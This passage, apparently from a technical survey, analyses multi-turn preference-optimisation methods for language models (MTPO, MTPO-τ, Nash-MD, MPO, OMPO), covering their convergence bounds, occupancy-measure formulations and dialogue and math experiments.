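In this example, a heavier penalty doesn't improve the bound, because $\bar Q$ grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the two cancel. The bound grows with the cube of the number of turns and the square of $\log(1/\mu_{\min})$. For a language model, the logarithm can be very large because an action is a whole reply. If the least likely reply has 100 tokens, each with probability one in a million, the logarithm is 200 times larger than in the example, and the number of iterations rises from 24 million to about a trillion.

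The penalty also changes the equilibrium that the algorithm approaches. *The Harder Path* (2026), which studies two-player games where the players see only sampled results, describes the general trade-off. A heavier penalty speeds up convergence, but the exploitability of the penalised equilibrium in the original game can grow in proportion to the penalty weight. In the conversation game, a rival's win rate against the penalised equilibrium is at most 1/2 plus $\alpha$ times the rival's divergence from the reference. Over ten turns with $\mu_{\min} = 0.001$, that divergence can reach 69. To guarantee an exploitability of at most 0.1, a developer would need an $\alpha$ of about 0.0014, and the main bound would then take more than 150 million iterations to fall below 1.

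These are worst-case figures, and actual convergence can be much faster. In the three-option cycle from the first section, with an even reference policy, $\alpha = 0.1$ and a constant step of $\eta = 1$, each update brings a policy near the equilibrium about 10% closer to it. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that, for single responses, the last policy's error also shrinks by a constant factor per round. The MTPO theorem is useful mostly for showing that the last policy converges over many turns, and it gives little guidance on how long to train.

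### MTPO-τ and its relation to Nash-MD

Nash-MD uses the geometric mixture from the first section, written $\pi_t^\alpha$ here, both as the starting point of each update and as the opponent. MTPO's update also starts from this mixture, since its formula contains the same powers of $\pi_t$ and $\mu$. Munos and colleagues point out that, for single responses, the two methods therefore differ only in the opponent, which is the mixture in Nash-MD and the current policy in MTPO.

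MTPO-τ is the multi-turn version of Nash-MD. Its update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_t^\alpha(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(\eta\,Q_\alpha^{\pi_t^\alpha,\pi_t^\alpha}(s,a)\big).$$

The Q-function uses the mixture both to finish the conversation and as the opponent. (A sentence in the paper's main text describes it only as the opponent, but the formula that follows and the proof in the appendix use it for both.) For single responses, it doesn't matter which policy finishes the conversation, because nothing comes after the reply. With several turns, the proof relies on the mixture finishing it. The lemma then gives the mixture's score against itself, which is exactly 1/2, minus the equilibrium's score against the mixture, which is at least 1/2. If $\pi_t$ finished the conversations, the terms would no longer add up to this difference.

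The appendix's bound for MTPO-τ is a quarter of its bound for MTPO. In the ten-turn example, the MTPO-τ bound falls below 1 after about 380,000 iterations. Nash-MD's bound does not depend on $\mu_{\min}$, which Munos and colleagues count as an advantage over MTPO. MTPO-τ loses this advantage when there are several turns, because a Q-value then includes the penalties for later turns, and the proof uses $\mu_{\min}$ to bound them.

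MTPO takes less compute than MTPO-τ, since it needs no extra mixture policy and avoids the approximate token-by-token mixing described in the first section. MTPO-τ still did better in the dialogue experiments. Shani and colleagues suspect that a nearly deterministic policy produces two very similar conversations, so the policy learns little from comparing them, and that the mixture keeps the conversations more varied.

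### The same update with a fixed reward

Replacing the win rate in the Q-function with a learned Bradley-Terry reward for the finished transcript turns MTPO into a multi-turn form of RLHF. The update and the theorem keep the same form, but the last policy converges to the one that maximises the expected reward minus the penalty. Shani and colleagues use this as a baseline. Unlike MTPO's win rates, the learned reward does not change with the current policy.

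A fixed reward makes the problem much easier. With exact Q-values and the largest permitted step, $\eta = 1/\alpha$, the policy is correct at the last turn after one round, because nothing follows that turn. It is correct at the turn before after two rounds, and a ten-turn conversation is solved after ten rounds. In the game this can fail, because the opponent changes whenever the policy does.

The two methods also use different scales. The proof assumes final rewards between 0 and 1, which holds for win rates but not for Bradley-Terry rewards, which are unbounded. The bound for RLHF therefore applies only after rescaling. The same $\alpha$ can also be a light penalty in one method and a heavy one in the other. For each method, Shani and colleagues tried six values of $\alpha$ between 0.0025 and 0.1. They chose values between 0.0025 and 0.01, well below the 0.1 in the ten-turn example.

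### What the neural version drops

The theorem requires a table of exact Q-values for every possible transcript. The version for language models samples two conversations per prompt, and a preference model trained beforehand gives the probability that one beats the other. The algorithm uses this probability in place of a win rate against everything the policy might produce. A second network estimates the value of each state, and a policy-gradient step makes replies with above-average Q-values more likely while penalising divergence from the reference.

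This step leaves out the term that keeps the new policy close to the current one. Shani and colleagues argue that the penalty for moving away from the reference policy already provides stability, and they compare this to the Follow-the-Regularized-Leader algorithm. But that algorithm adds up the payoffs from all earlier rounds, so its choices change slowly, whereas the neural version uses only the latest comparisons.

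The three-option cycle shows the effect of the missing term. Suppose the reference policy chooses A, B and C equally often, $\alpha = 0.05$, and the current policy chooses them with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The full update with $\eta = 1$ gives 39.7%, 29.7% and 30.7%, slightly closer to the equilibrium of one third each. Without the term, the best policy against the current one is 32%, 23% and 45%, and the next round gives 14%, 45% and 40%. The policy moves away from the equilibrium and circles it. In this game, that happens whenever $\alpha$ is below about 0.096. All the values chosen for the dialogue experiments are below that threshold.

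The neural version takes small gradient steps instead of jumping to the best choice each time, so it doesn't necessarily circle in this way. Its stability depends on the learning rate, which the theorem doesn't cover. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* describes the missing term as necessary, as far as is known, for the last policy to converge exponentially fast in general. *Towards General Preference Alignment* keeps the term in its method for image generators to make the updates more stable. Shani and colleagues themselves expect that restoring it would help.

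The neural version also normalises the estimated advantages (each reply's Q-value minus the value of the state) within each batch. If the advantages typically vary by about 0.1, normalising them to vary by about 1 makes their influence ten times larger relative to the direct penalty. The policy may then be playing a game with a much lighter penalty than the stated $\alpha$.

In MTPO-τ, the theoretical weight of the reference in the mixture is $\alpha\eta_t = 2/(t+2)$, which shrinks towards zero. The experiments instead use a constant weight, the $\tau$ in the name, set to 0.0375. The theoretical weight would fall below that after about 50 rounds.

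Training lasted 50,000 steps with a batch size of 16. That takes nearly six days at the reported speed of about one step every ten seconds. The 24 million iterations in the example would take more than seven years at the same speed, even if a step on one small batch counted as a full iteration.

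## Testing whole-conversation feedback against turn-by-turn feedback

MTPO learns from comparisons of finished conversations. These cost more to collect than comparisons of single replies, so they are worth collecting only if they lead to a noticeably better policy. Shani and colleagues used a simulated teacher and student to test whether they do.

### The argument for judging whole conversations

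The argument has four premises:

1. Only the finished transcript shows whether a conversation achieved its aim.
2. The quality of a reply depends on how the user reacts and what the assistant does next.
3. A rater who compares two replies has not seen any of this and has to guess.
4. The guesses are wrong in a consistent direction, so collecting more of them does not help.

In the clarifying-question example, all four hold by construction. In real conversations the first two are hard to dispute, but the other two may not hold. An experienced rater may guess well, and errors that differ from rater to rater average out. Shani and colleagues warn of "destructive biases" in turn-level labels but do not measure them. A developer can also avoid the guessing by playing out both replies to the end of the conversation and having the rater compare the endings.

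### The case against

Labelling every turn yields far more labels than labelling whole conversations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the rater picks one of two replies, the conversation continues from the chosen one, and each turn becomes a separate training example. A ten-turn conversation with two candidates per turn yields ten labels from 20 replies, while comparing two complete ten-turn conversations yields only one label from the same number of replies.

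That one label is also noisy. Suppose the rater picks the conversation with the higher total quality, and the quality of each reply varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A conversation whose opening is better by one unit then wins only about 59% of the time, because the other nine turns together matter more. It takes about 80 verdicts for the better opening to have a 95% chance of winning the majority. A rater who compares the openings directly and is right 80% of the time needs about five comparisons. The 80 verdicts can also inform the other nine turns, but someone has to read 160 transcripts to give them. Five transcripts with a label at every turn would provide five direct comparisons for each of the ten turns.

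More data reduces noise but not bias, so the better choice depends partly on how many labels are available. With few labels, slightly biased turn-level feedback could easily produce a better policy than whole-conversation feedback.

Real users also have trouble comparing whole conversations, because after discussing a problem with one assistant they can't come to the second conversation fresh. Simulated users don't have this difficulty.

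### Education Dialogue

In Education Dialogue, the policy is a teacher and the environment is a student. Shani and colleagues first had Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, write lessons of roughly 10 to 15 turns, playing both parts. Each prompt specified a topic, such as photosynthesis or Napoleon, and gave each character a set of habits. The student might prefer hands-on activities and become anxious without them, while the teacher might prefer lecturing and blame the student if that failed. The teacher did not know the student's preference in advance. The lists of habits allow 480 combinations for each topic. The released *Education Dialogue Dataset* contains 40,000 training conversations and 7,234 test conversations.

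They then trained two smaller models to imitate these lessons, one as the teacher and one as the student. Both came from T5, an older family of Google language models, and had either 770 million or 3 billion parameters. They had the two models produce new lessons together and asked Gemini Ultra to compare these lessons in pairs. They used these judgments to train a Bradley-Terry reward model for RLHF and a pairwise preference model for MTPO.

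The judging prompt calls for clear and enthusiastic teaching, active participation and a student who feels comfortable asking questions. It lists these as elements "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic" and does not mention accuracy. In one published example, the teacher names "Ottoman Russia" as one of the Central Powers in the First World War, and the prompt does not tell the judge to penalise the error.

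The criteria probably make the test easier for turn-level feedback. In the paper's example of a losing lesson on the periodic table, the teacher calls class discussions a waste of time and tells the student that not understanding is "your own fault". A rater could mark down either reply without seeing the rest of the lesson.

### Two ways to judge a single turn

For the turn-level baselines, the teacher model wrote two candidate replies at each turn, and Shani and colleagues labelled these pairs in two ways:

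- In the *predicted* version (their "single-turn-reward"), the judge reads the conversation so far and both replies, and says which one "will lead to a better interaction".
- In the *played-out* version ("single-turn-value"), the conversation continues from each reply to the end, and the judge compares the two finished lessons using the original prompt.

Even in the predicted version, the judge is asked to think ahead, so neither set of labels comes from a short-sighted rater like the one in the clarifying-question example. Training one policy with RLHF and one with Nash-MD on each set of labels gives four baselines.

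A second model, Flan-T5 XL, judged the first round of results. Each figure below is the row method's average win rate. Each comparison used 1,600 conversations and three training runs of each method.

| | Starting model | RLHF, predicted | Nash-MD, predicted | RLHF, played out | Nash-MD, played out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 0.788 | 0.601 | 0.672 | 0.592 | 0.550 |
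| MTPO | 0.909 | 0.608 | 0.719 | 0.604 | 0.702 |
| MTPO-τ | 0.907 | 0.646 | 0.758 | 0.634 | 0.730 |

All three methods trained on whole conversations beat all four baselines. Shani and colleagues call the difference significant, which is fair for the two versions of MTPO but doubtful for multi-turn RLHF. Multi-turn RLHF had win rates of 0.550 against played-out Nash-MD and 0.592 against played-out RLHF, with standard deviations across runs of 0.073 and 0.053. It also beat the starting model less often (0.788) than either single-turn RLHF policy did (0.836 and 0.803).

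The two baselines also test the third premise, that raters guess badly how a conversation will go. If bad guesses mattered much, policies trained on played-out labels should beat those trained on predicted labels, but they won slightly less than half of their comparisons: 0.485 for RLHF and 0.490 for Nash-MD. Gemini may predict well because its criteria concern manner, which is visible in a single reply. Or the played-out labels may have been less biased but noisier, since each one depends on a single random continuation. Either way, this experiment gives little support to the idea that raters need to see how the conversation ends.

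Shani and colleagues offer three conjectures about why whole-conversation training did better. The first is that turn-level models are very inaccurate because the effect of one reply is hard to capture. The second is that even an accurate estimate of a reply's value goes out of date as the policy changes. The third is that turn-level labels compare only replies to the same conversation so far. The second and third fit the results better than the first because they apply to the played-out labels as much as to the predicted ones. The training method may also explain the difference, since the experiment changes both the feedback and the algorithm. The multi-turn methods estimate how each reply affects later turns, while the baselines treat every turn as a separate problem.

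The experiment also doesn't settle the argument about cost, because the paper does not report how many labels each method received.

### Why Nash training did worse on single turns

With turn-level labels, Nash-MD did worse than RLHF. It won 37.2% of its comparisons with RLHF when both used predicted labels, and 43.2% when both used played-out labels. With whole-conversation labels, the order reversed, and MTPO-τ beat multi-turn RLHF in 58.8% of comparisons.

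Shani and colleagues conjecture that Nash-MD finds the equilibrium of an inaccurate preference model and so inherits its mistakes, while RLHF stays closer to the reference policy. They don't report how far either policy moved. Nash-MD with predicted labels beat the starting model only 65% of the time, compared with 84% for RLHF, and this could also be because the Nash-MD policy hardly moved from the starting model. A poorly chosen penalty may also explain the result, since the paper lists training settings only for the multi-turn methods. The KL divergence of each policy from the reference would help distinguish these explanations.

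### The same judge for training and scoring

Shani and colleagues then had Gemini Ultra judge the strongest candidates, with 1,000 conversations per comparison. The single-turn baseline in these comparisons was RLHF with predicted labels.

| | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 0.548 | 0.820 |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 0.723 | 0.951 |
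| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 0.712 | 0.861 |

Whole-conversation labels improve RLHF slightly in the smaller model and substantially in the larger one. A more capable teacher may make better use of what the student reveals early on, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the paper doesn't report how much these figures vary between runs. This round also lacks the played-out baseline, so the largest gains in the paper are over a baseline that had no information about how a lesson ended.

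Gemini Ultra wrote the original lessons, labelled the training pairs and judged these results. Shani and colleagues argue that this is appropriate because the goal in their environment is to match Gemini's preferences, and human raters would only be a proxy for them. Their argument is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a policy that has learned to exploit a quirk of Gemini's would score as well as one that teaches better.

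The Flan-T5 results are weak evidence that some of this happened. Flan-T5 did not label the training data, and it gave MTPO-τ a much smaller lead over multi-turn RLHF, 0.588 compared with Gemini's 0.712 or 0.861. Flan-T5 isn't simply a less decisive judge, because it scored MTPO-τ against the starting model at 0.907, close to Gemini's 0.914 for the smaller model. The paper doesn't say which model size the Flan-T5 results come from, so size might explain part of the difference. MTPO-τ also generated two conversations per prompt, while RLHF generated one, and used a quarter of the penalty weight. Both differences could contribute to its lead under either judge. A later section considers whether cyclic preferences explain any of the lead.

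A panel of judges would reduce the dependence on one model's preferences. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) uses five models to compare pairs of whole dialogues, both overall and on ten specific qualities.

The student is also a weakness. The same small model plays the student in training and testing, and the judge rewards lessons in which the student seems comfortable, so a teacher could score well by finding phrases that make this particular model sound enthusiastic. In several of the published sample lessons, the student thanks the teacher and then adds "You're welcome" in the same line, so its reactions are at best a rough guide to a real pupil's.

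### Car Dealer

The second experiment has a known reward. It uses Car Dealer, a task from LMRL-Gym, which is a collection of dialogue tasks for reinforcement learning. The policy plays a dealer who tries to sell a car for as much as possible. The dealer and the customer are both T5 models with 770 million parameters. Flan-T5 extracts the sale price from the finished conversation, and this price is the reward. For MTPO, a Bradley-Terry formula converts the prices from two conversations into a preference between them.

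| Feedback | Method | Average reward (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact reward | Standard reinforcement learning | 58.4 (± 0.3) |
| Exact preference | MTPO | 57.1 (± 0.2) |
| Learned reward model | Multi-turn RLHF | 53.2 (± 0.3) |
| Learned preference model | MTPO | 58.6 (± 0.3) |

Shani and colleagues conclude that MTPO learns as well as standard reinforcement learning, even though it is trained only on comparisons. With exact feedback, it scored 1.3 points lower, and the intervals do not overlap. The gap is still small for a method that receives no prices. MTPO is also trained to win comparisons, which can conflict with raising the average price, as with the cautious and bold openings in the second section.

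With learned models, MTPO beat RLHF by 5.4 points, even though a reward explains these preferences perfectly. Shani and colleagues suggest, much as Swamy and colleagues did for SPO, that a preference model may generalise better than a reward model. But MTPO also scored 1.5 points higher with the learned preference model than with the exact preferences that model was trained to imitate. Something other than the accuracy of the feedback must therefore affect these scores, perhaps the smoothness of the learned model's predictions.

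All four methods learn from the outcome of the whole conversation. Car Dealer has no turn-level baseline, so its results don't show which kind of feedback is better.

### Larger models

Searches of work from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of either experiment on a larger model. The closest comparison is *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), which trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in conversation with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that played the user. Its method, REFUEL, picks a random turn in a conversation generated with the current policy, samples two replies at that turn, and continues the conversation from each reply to the end. It then applies REBEL's regression to the two replies, using the difference in reward between the two finished conversations. The user's replies make that difference noisy, but on average it equals the difference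 between the two replies' Q-values.

With GPT-4 as the judge, REFUEL consistently beat DPO and REBEL, which treated the earlier turns as fixed context, and it did better at later turns. The trained model also outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on long conversations. Gao, Zhan and colleagues attribute the gain to *covariate shift*, which affects single-turn methods because they train on histories written by an older policy but then have to continue their own. REFUEL's pairs are like the played-out pairs in Education Dialogue, except that the current policy generates new ones in every round. Its success suggests that out-of-date labels may have been a bigger problem for the Education Dialogue baseline than the shared history. REFUEL uses an existing reward model and a simulated user, so its results support training on whole-conversation outcomes but don't test the preference game.

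Several later projects still work one reply at a time. *EduDial* (2025), another teacher–student corpus, trains its teacher on 20,550 pairs of single replies, each under 1,000 tokens to keep training efficient. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) scores an 8-billion-parameter tutor by the predicted chance that the student's next answer is correct, which is closer to learning than any criterion used by Education Dialogue's judge. *InterMT* (2025) models human preferences about conversations with images, both for single turns and for whole conversations. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) builds its preference pairs from several candidate replies generated at each turn.

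## Adding up comparisons made at every turn

Turn-level labels are easier to collect than verdicts on finished conversations, and Wu and colleagues build them into the game itself. Two assistants still hold separate conversations that start from the same prompt, but a rater now compares the two transcripts after every turn. A player's payoff is the sum of its win probabilities:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\big[P(\xi_h \succ \xi'_h)\big],$$

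where $\xi_h$ is the player's transcript up to and including its reply at turn $h$, and $\xi'_h$ is the opponent's. The rater at turn five therefore reads five turns from each assistant, and the two histories may differ completely. The payoff runs from 0 to $H$, and a policy that plays itself gets $H/2$.

Because every verdict concerns a pair of transcripts, the value function needs two states. The pairwise value $V_h^{\pi,\pi'}(s,s')$ is the expected sum of the remaining verdicts when the first player's conversation has reached $s$ and the opponent's has reached $s'$. The pairwise Q-function also fixes both players' next replies, $a$ and $a'$. If $r(s,a,s',a')$ is the probability that the first player wins the comparison made right after those replies, then

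$$Q_h^{\pi,\pi'}(s,a,s',a') = \mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}^{\pi,\pi'}(s_{h+1},s'_{h+1})\big] + r(s,a,s',a').$$

In the earlier example of the clarifying question, if the opponent always answers immediately, asking wins the first comparison with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.8, so its Q-value is 0.9. Answering immediately ties both comparisons, so its Q-value is 1.

### Which conversation wins the sum

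Compared with a tie, asking the question loses 0.4 at the first turn and gains only 0.3 at the second. The immediate answer therefore wins the summed game, even though raters prefer the finished conversation that includes the question 80% of the time.

If the conversation lasted one more turn and raters again preferred the version with the question 80% of the time, asking the question would score 1.7 out of 3 and win. So the solution depends on how long the conversation continues after the question starts to help. The mismatch can be much larger than in this example. An assistant that wins 60% of each of the first nine comparisons and 10% of the tenth scores 5.5 out of 10, so it wins the sum even though raters prefer its rival's finished conversation 90% of the time.

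Early replies also carry more weight than late ones because each transcript includes every reply so far. In a ten-turn conversation, the first reply appears in all ten comparisons and the last in only one. If a reply had equal influence on every comparison it appears in, the first would count ten times as much as the last.

Wu and colleagues argue that early turns should count for more, so that if two conversations are similar overall, the one that starts better gets more credit. Their reason is that people usually master simpler and earlier tasks before harder ones. This supports teaching skills in a certain order, but it doesn't show that users care more about the start of a conversation.

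Their other reasons concern the quality of the training signal. Labels at every turn enrich the dataset and help show which step went wrong. If a user asks three unrelated questions, the second and third answers only add noise to a judgement of the first. A mathematical solution can also contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer, so judging only the outcome might not penalise the mistake.

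The point about noise is valid, but it concerns how fast a policy learns. When the questions are unrelated, both payoffs lead to the same best answers. The point about wrong steps applies to a rater who checks only the final answer, since one who reads the whole solution can penalize the mistake at the end.

For tasks where the final result matters, Wu and colleagues suggest using the final verdict alone, or its average with the turn-level verdict. With the average, the clarifying question would still lose, scoring $(0.1+0.8)/2 = 0.45$ when a tie is 0.5. It would win only if the final verdict had more than 4/3 times the weight of the turn-level verdict.

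### Occupancy measures

As before, each player sees only its own transcript, like a deployed assistant. The Q-value depends on the opponent's state $s'$, which the player can't see, so the player has to average over the transcripts the opponent could have produced by that turn, weighted by their probability. Those probabilities depend on what the opponent did earlier, so the usual methods for Markov games, which solve one state at a time, don't work here.

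Wu and colleagues get around this by changing what the players choose. The *occupancy measure* $d_h(s,a)$ is the probability that a policy's conversation reaches state $s$ at turn $h$ and that the policy then gives reply $a$. Once the first prompt is fixed, the two conversations are independent, so the probability of a pair of states and replies is a product. The payoff becomes

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{s,a,s',a'} d_h(s,a)\; r(s,a,s',a')\; d'_h(s',a'),$$

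which is linear in each player's occupancy measure, though not in the reply probabilities.

Not every table of numbers is a possible occupancy measure. The visits to a state must equal the arrivals from the turn before:

$$\sum_a d_{h+1}(s,a) = \sum_{\tilde s,\tilde a} f(s \mid \tilde s,\tilde a)\, d_h(\tilde s,\tilde a),$$

where $f$ gives the probabilities of the user's replies. Suppose the assistant in the laptop example asks about the charger's light 80% of the time, and the user then says that it is off 60% of the time. The conversation reaches that point with probability 0.48, so the occupancies of the possible next replies must add up to 0.48. If suggesting another socket has an occupancy of 0.36, the assistant suggests it $0.36/0.48 = 75\%$ of the time when it gets there. The same division turns any valid table into a policy that looks only at its own conversation.

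The constraints are linear, so the average of several valid tables is also valid. A developer can therefore average the tables from all of training and convert the result into one policy instead of keeping a lottery. Averaging visits can fail when a verdict depends on two separate steps together, as in the rock-paper-scissors example, but it is safe in the summed game because each term depends only on the players' current states and replies.

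### MPO

The first algorithm, Multi-step Preference Optimization (MPO), updates the replies at each state separately:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_t(a \mid s)\,\exp\Big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{s',a' \sim d_h^{\pi_t}}\big[Q_h^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(s,a,s',a')\big]\Big).$$

The expectation averages over the transcripts the opponent may have at the same turn. Except for the summed payoff, this update is the same as the history-by-history update in the theory of SPO and as MTPO's update without the penalty.

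As before, the value difference lemma reduces the proof to bounding the regret at single states. Q-values can be as large as $H$, so with a suitable step size the regret at one state is at most $2H\sqrt{T\log(1/\pi_{\min})}$, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that the starting policy gives to any reply. Adding up $H$ turns, counting both players and dividing by $T$ gives an error of $4H^2\sqrt{\log(1/\pi_{\min})/T}$. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, MPO therefore needs at most

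$$T = \frac{16H^4\log(1/\pi_{\min})}{\epsilon^2}$$

updates. Wu and colleagues compare this with SPO's bound, which grows with $H^2$, and attribute the additional $H^2$ to the rewards before the final turn. It is really a matter of scale. The summed payoff goes up to $H$, so an error of $\epsilon$ in the total is only $\epsilon/H$ per turn. Written in terms of the error per turn, MPO's bound grows with $H^2$ too.

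### Predicting the next payoff

MPO improves the policy against the opponent of the round just finished. In self-play that opponent is the policy itself, which is about to change. The second algorithm, Optimistic Multi-step Preference Optimization (OMPO), corrects for this with a simple forecast: the payoffs will change in the next round by as much as they changed in the last one. If $r_t(s,a)$ is the average verdict on reply $a$ against the opponent of round $t$, the forecast is

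$$r_t + (r_t - r_{t-1}) = 2r_t - r_{t-1}.$$

With a single response, OMPO's update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\Big(\beta\big[2P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y \succ \pi_{t-1})\big]\Big).$$

In the earlier three-option cycle, suppose the policy's probability of A has just risen from 50% to 60% and that of B has fallen from 30% to 20%. C's win rate against the policy has risen from 0.53 to 0.57, but OMPO uses 0.60 instead.

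This small correction determines whether the policy moves toward the minimax winner or away from it. Near the even mixture with $\beta = 1$, each plain update increases the policy's distance from the mixture by about 0.5%, and each optimistic update reduces it by about 0.5%.

For a conversation, OMPO looks for a new occupancy measure that does well against the forecast and stays close to the old one:

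$$d^{t+1} = \arg\max_{d}\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\beta\,\big\langle d_h,\; 2r_t - r_{t-1}\big\rangle - \mathbb{D}(d_h, d^t_h)\Big),$$

where $\mathbb{D}$ measures the distance between two tables and $d$ must satisfy the flow constraints. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues show that for suitable choices of $\mathbb{D}$ nobody has to handle the tables directly. It is enough to compute Q-values for the forecast payoff and multiply the reply probabilities by $e^{\beta Q}$, with a small adjustment to how the Q-values and the step size are calculated.

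The forecast makes convergence faster for the following reason. A player loses ground only to the extent that its forecast was wrong, and the error is at most as large as the opponent's recent movement. The bound on each player's regret also contains a negative term that grows with the player's own movement. When the proof adds the two bounds, the movements cancel, and the total regret stays below a constant instead of growing with $\sqrt T$. The number of updates is then at most

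$$T = \frac{10H\log(1/d_{\min})}{\beta\epsilon},$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest occupancy under the starting policy and the step size $\beta$ stays fixed.

Wu and colleagues describe this as order $H/\epsilon$, but the logarithm also depends on $H$, because a transcript's probability is the product of its replies' probabilities. With ten turns, a least likely reply with probability 0.001, and a permitted error of 1, at which the best rival averages 0.6 per turn, MPO's bound is about 1.1 million updates. If the user's replies are fixed in advance, $d_{\min}$ can be as small as $0.001^{10}$, and with $\beta = 1/2$ OMPO's bound is about 14,000. Unpredictable users make $d_{\min}$ smaller and the bound larger. For a permitted error of 0.1, the two bounds are 110 million and 140,000.

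The forecast and the summed payoff are separate ideas. If a developer counts every comparison before the last as a tie, the summed game is the same as the whole-conversation game and OMPO's theorem still applies, so the faster rate is also available when only the finished conversation matters. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) uses the same kind of forecast for single responses and proves that the duality gap shrinks as $1/T$, where earlier results gave $1/\sqrt T$.

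Wu and colleagues emphasize this part of the work more in the journal version of their paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The abstract of that version presents OMPO and no longer mentions MPO.

The 2025 version tests both algorithms on ten random gridworlds, with up to 100 states and between 2 and 10 actions, where the Q-values can be calculated exactly. OMPO reached very low exploitability after about 100 updates, and MPO needed about 2,000. This fits the theory, except that the paper's formula for exploitability refers to the policy of a given round, while both theorems concern the average over rounds. In a game whose solution requires randomising, MPO's policies should circle outwards from round to round, as they do in the three-option cycle. Either the plots show average policies, or the random games had solutions that needed little randomisation.

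### What the language-model version computes

A table of every possible conversation is out of reach for a language model, so the practical version of MPO works from samples. In each round it does the following:

1. The current policy writes a conversation.
2. At each turn, the policy writes alternative replies to the same history, for a total of five.
3. A preference model compares the replies, and each reply gets its average win rate.
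4. Training adjusts the policy so that $\log\big(\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s)/\pi_t(a \mid s)\big)$ matches $\beta$ times the reply's estimated Q-value minus the Q-value of a tie.

A reply that ties with the others keeps its probability. The fourth step replaces the normalising constant with the value it would have if every comparison were a tie. For OMPO, the preference model also compares the best and worst new replies with the five replies from the previous round, which gives the second term of the forecast.

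In the theory, the opponent has its own history, but in this procedure both replies follow the same one. Wu and colleagues justify this by noting that the two players' states have the same distribution. But two conversations drawn independently from the same distribution usually differ, and as the MTPO example showed, replacing separate histories with a shared one can reverse the order of two replies.

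The second shortcut ignores comparisons at later turns. The theoretical Q-value adds up all the remaining comparisons, and the algorithm can estimate it by continuing the conversation to its end after each reply. But for the main experiment, Wu and colleagues replace it with the comparison at the current turn. In the three-turn version of the clarifying-question example, asking has a full Q-value of 1.7 against 1.5 for a tie, so a learner with the right Q-values would ask. Counting only the current turn, asking scores 0.1 against 0.5 for a tie, so the learner would answer immediately. With both shortcuts, the experiment in effect trains on the turn-by-turn game.

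### MT-Bench-101

The dialogue experiment starts from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, and uses MT-Bench-101, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations covering 13 skills. PairRM, a small model that compares pairs of texts, supplies the preferences. GPT-4o mini then rates every turn from 1 to 10, and a conversation's score is the average of its ratings.

The baselines include DPO and two related methods, SPPO (a different method from SPO) and Step-DPO. Like MPO, SPPO fits the policy's log-probabilities to win rates, but it treats the whole conversation as a single response. Step-DPO applies DPO's loss to pairs of replies at a single turn. Each method ran for three rounds of training, and the table gives its best score.

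| Method | What the preference model compares | Best score | Round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | – | 6.223 | – |
| DPO | Finished conversations | 6.361 | 1 |
| SPPO | Finished conversations | 6.577 | 3 |
| Step-DPO | Replies at one turn | 6.553 | 2 |
| MPO | Replies at one turn | 6.735 | 2 |
| OMPO | Replies at one turn | 6.776 | 3 |

The gap of 0.18 between Step-DPO and MPO in this table comes from the loss, because both methods select their training pairs in the same way. MPO's loss uses the size of a win rate and not only its direction. The gap of 0.16 between SPPO and MPO comes mostly from MPO judging single turns instead of finished conversations, because their losses are similar. A separate test supports this explanation. After one round, MPO scored 6.630 with turn-level verdicts but only 6.459 with verdicts on the finished conversation, about the same as SPPO's 6.475.

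The difference between OMPO and MPO is only 0.04, and the table has no measure of variation between runs. OMPO uses MPO's update in the first round because there is no previous policy to compare with, so the forecast affected only the updates in the second and third rounds. Those two updates were approximate, so a theorem about thousands of exact updates has little bearing on them.

Turn-level feedback produced the better policy here, whereas whole-conversation feedback did so in Education Dialogue. The scoring methods probably explain much of this difference, since in each experiment the better policy came from the labels that more closely resembled the final scoring. In Education Dialogue, a judge compared finished lessons, and the student reacted to the teacher. MT-Bench-101 averages scores over single turns and uses scripted user messages, which don't react to what the model writes. An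 assistant that asks a question therefore cannot get a useful answer unless the next message happens to contain one. Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker result for whole-conversation feedback to neighbouring questions being unrelated.

Most of OMPO's improvement came from skills that a judge can assess one reply at a time. Its score rose from 6.48 to 7.64 for changing the format of an earlier answer and from 6.53 to 7.42 for rewording the content. It improved less than Step-DPO at asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous, rising from 5.82 to 6.19 while Step-DPO reached 6.39. Its score for mathematical reasoning over several turns fell slightly, from 4.46 to 4.31.

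Wu and colleagues tried the longer estimate of the Q-value, with comparisons from all the remaining turns. It slightly raised MPO's win rate against the starting model in the first two rounds and made little difference by the third. They conclude that comparisons from the current turn are enough. That may be true for this benchmark, where the users are scripted and a policy gains little by planning ahead, but it probably wouldn't hold for a negotiation or a tutoring session.

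### Mathematical reasoning

In the second experiment, each action is one step in solving a math problem, with no user replies between steps. The starting model is Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the training set has 10,795 problems, and a preference model based on Llama 3 makes the comparisons. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and MATH, which contains harder competition problems.

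| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 85.6 | 55.4 |
| Step-DPO, with GPT-4 locating the first error | 86.8 | 58.4 |
| Step-DPO, with the Llama 3 preference model | 87.5 | 56.2 |
| MPO | 87.3 | 57.9 |
| OMPO | 87.8 | 57.9 |

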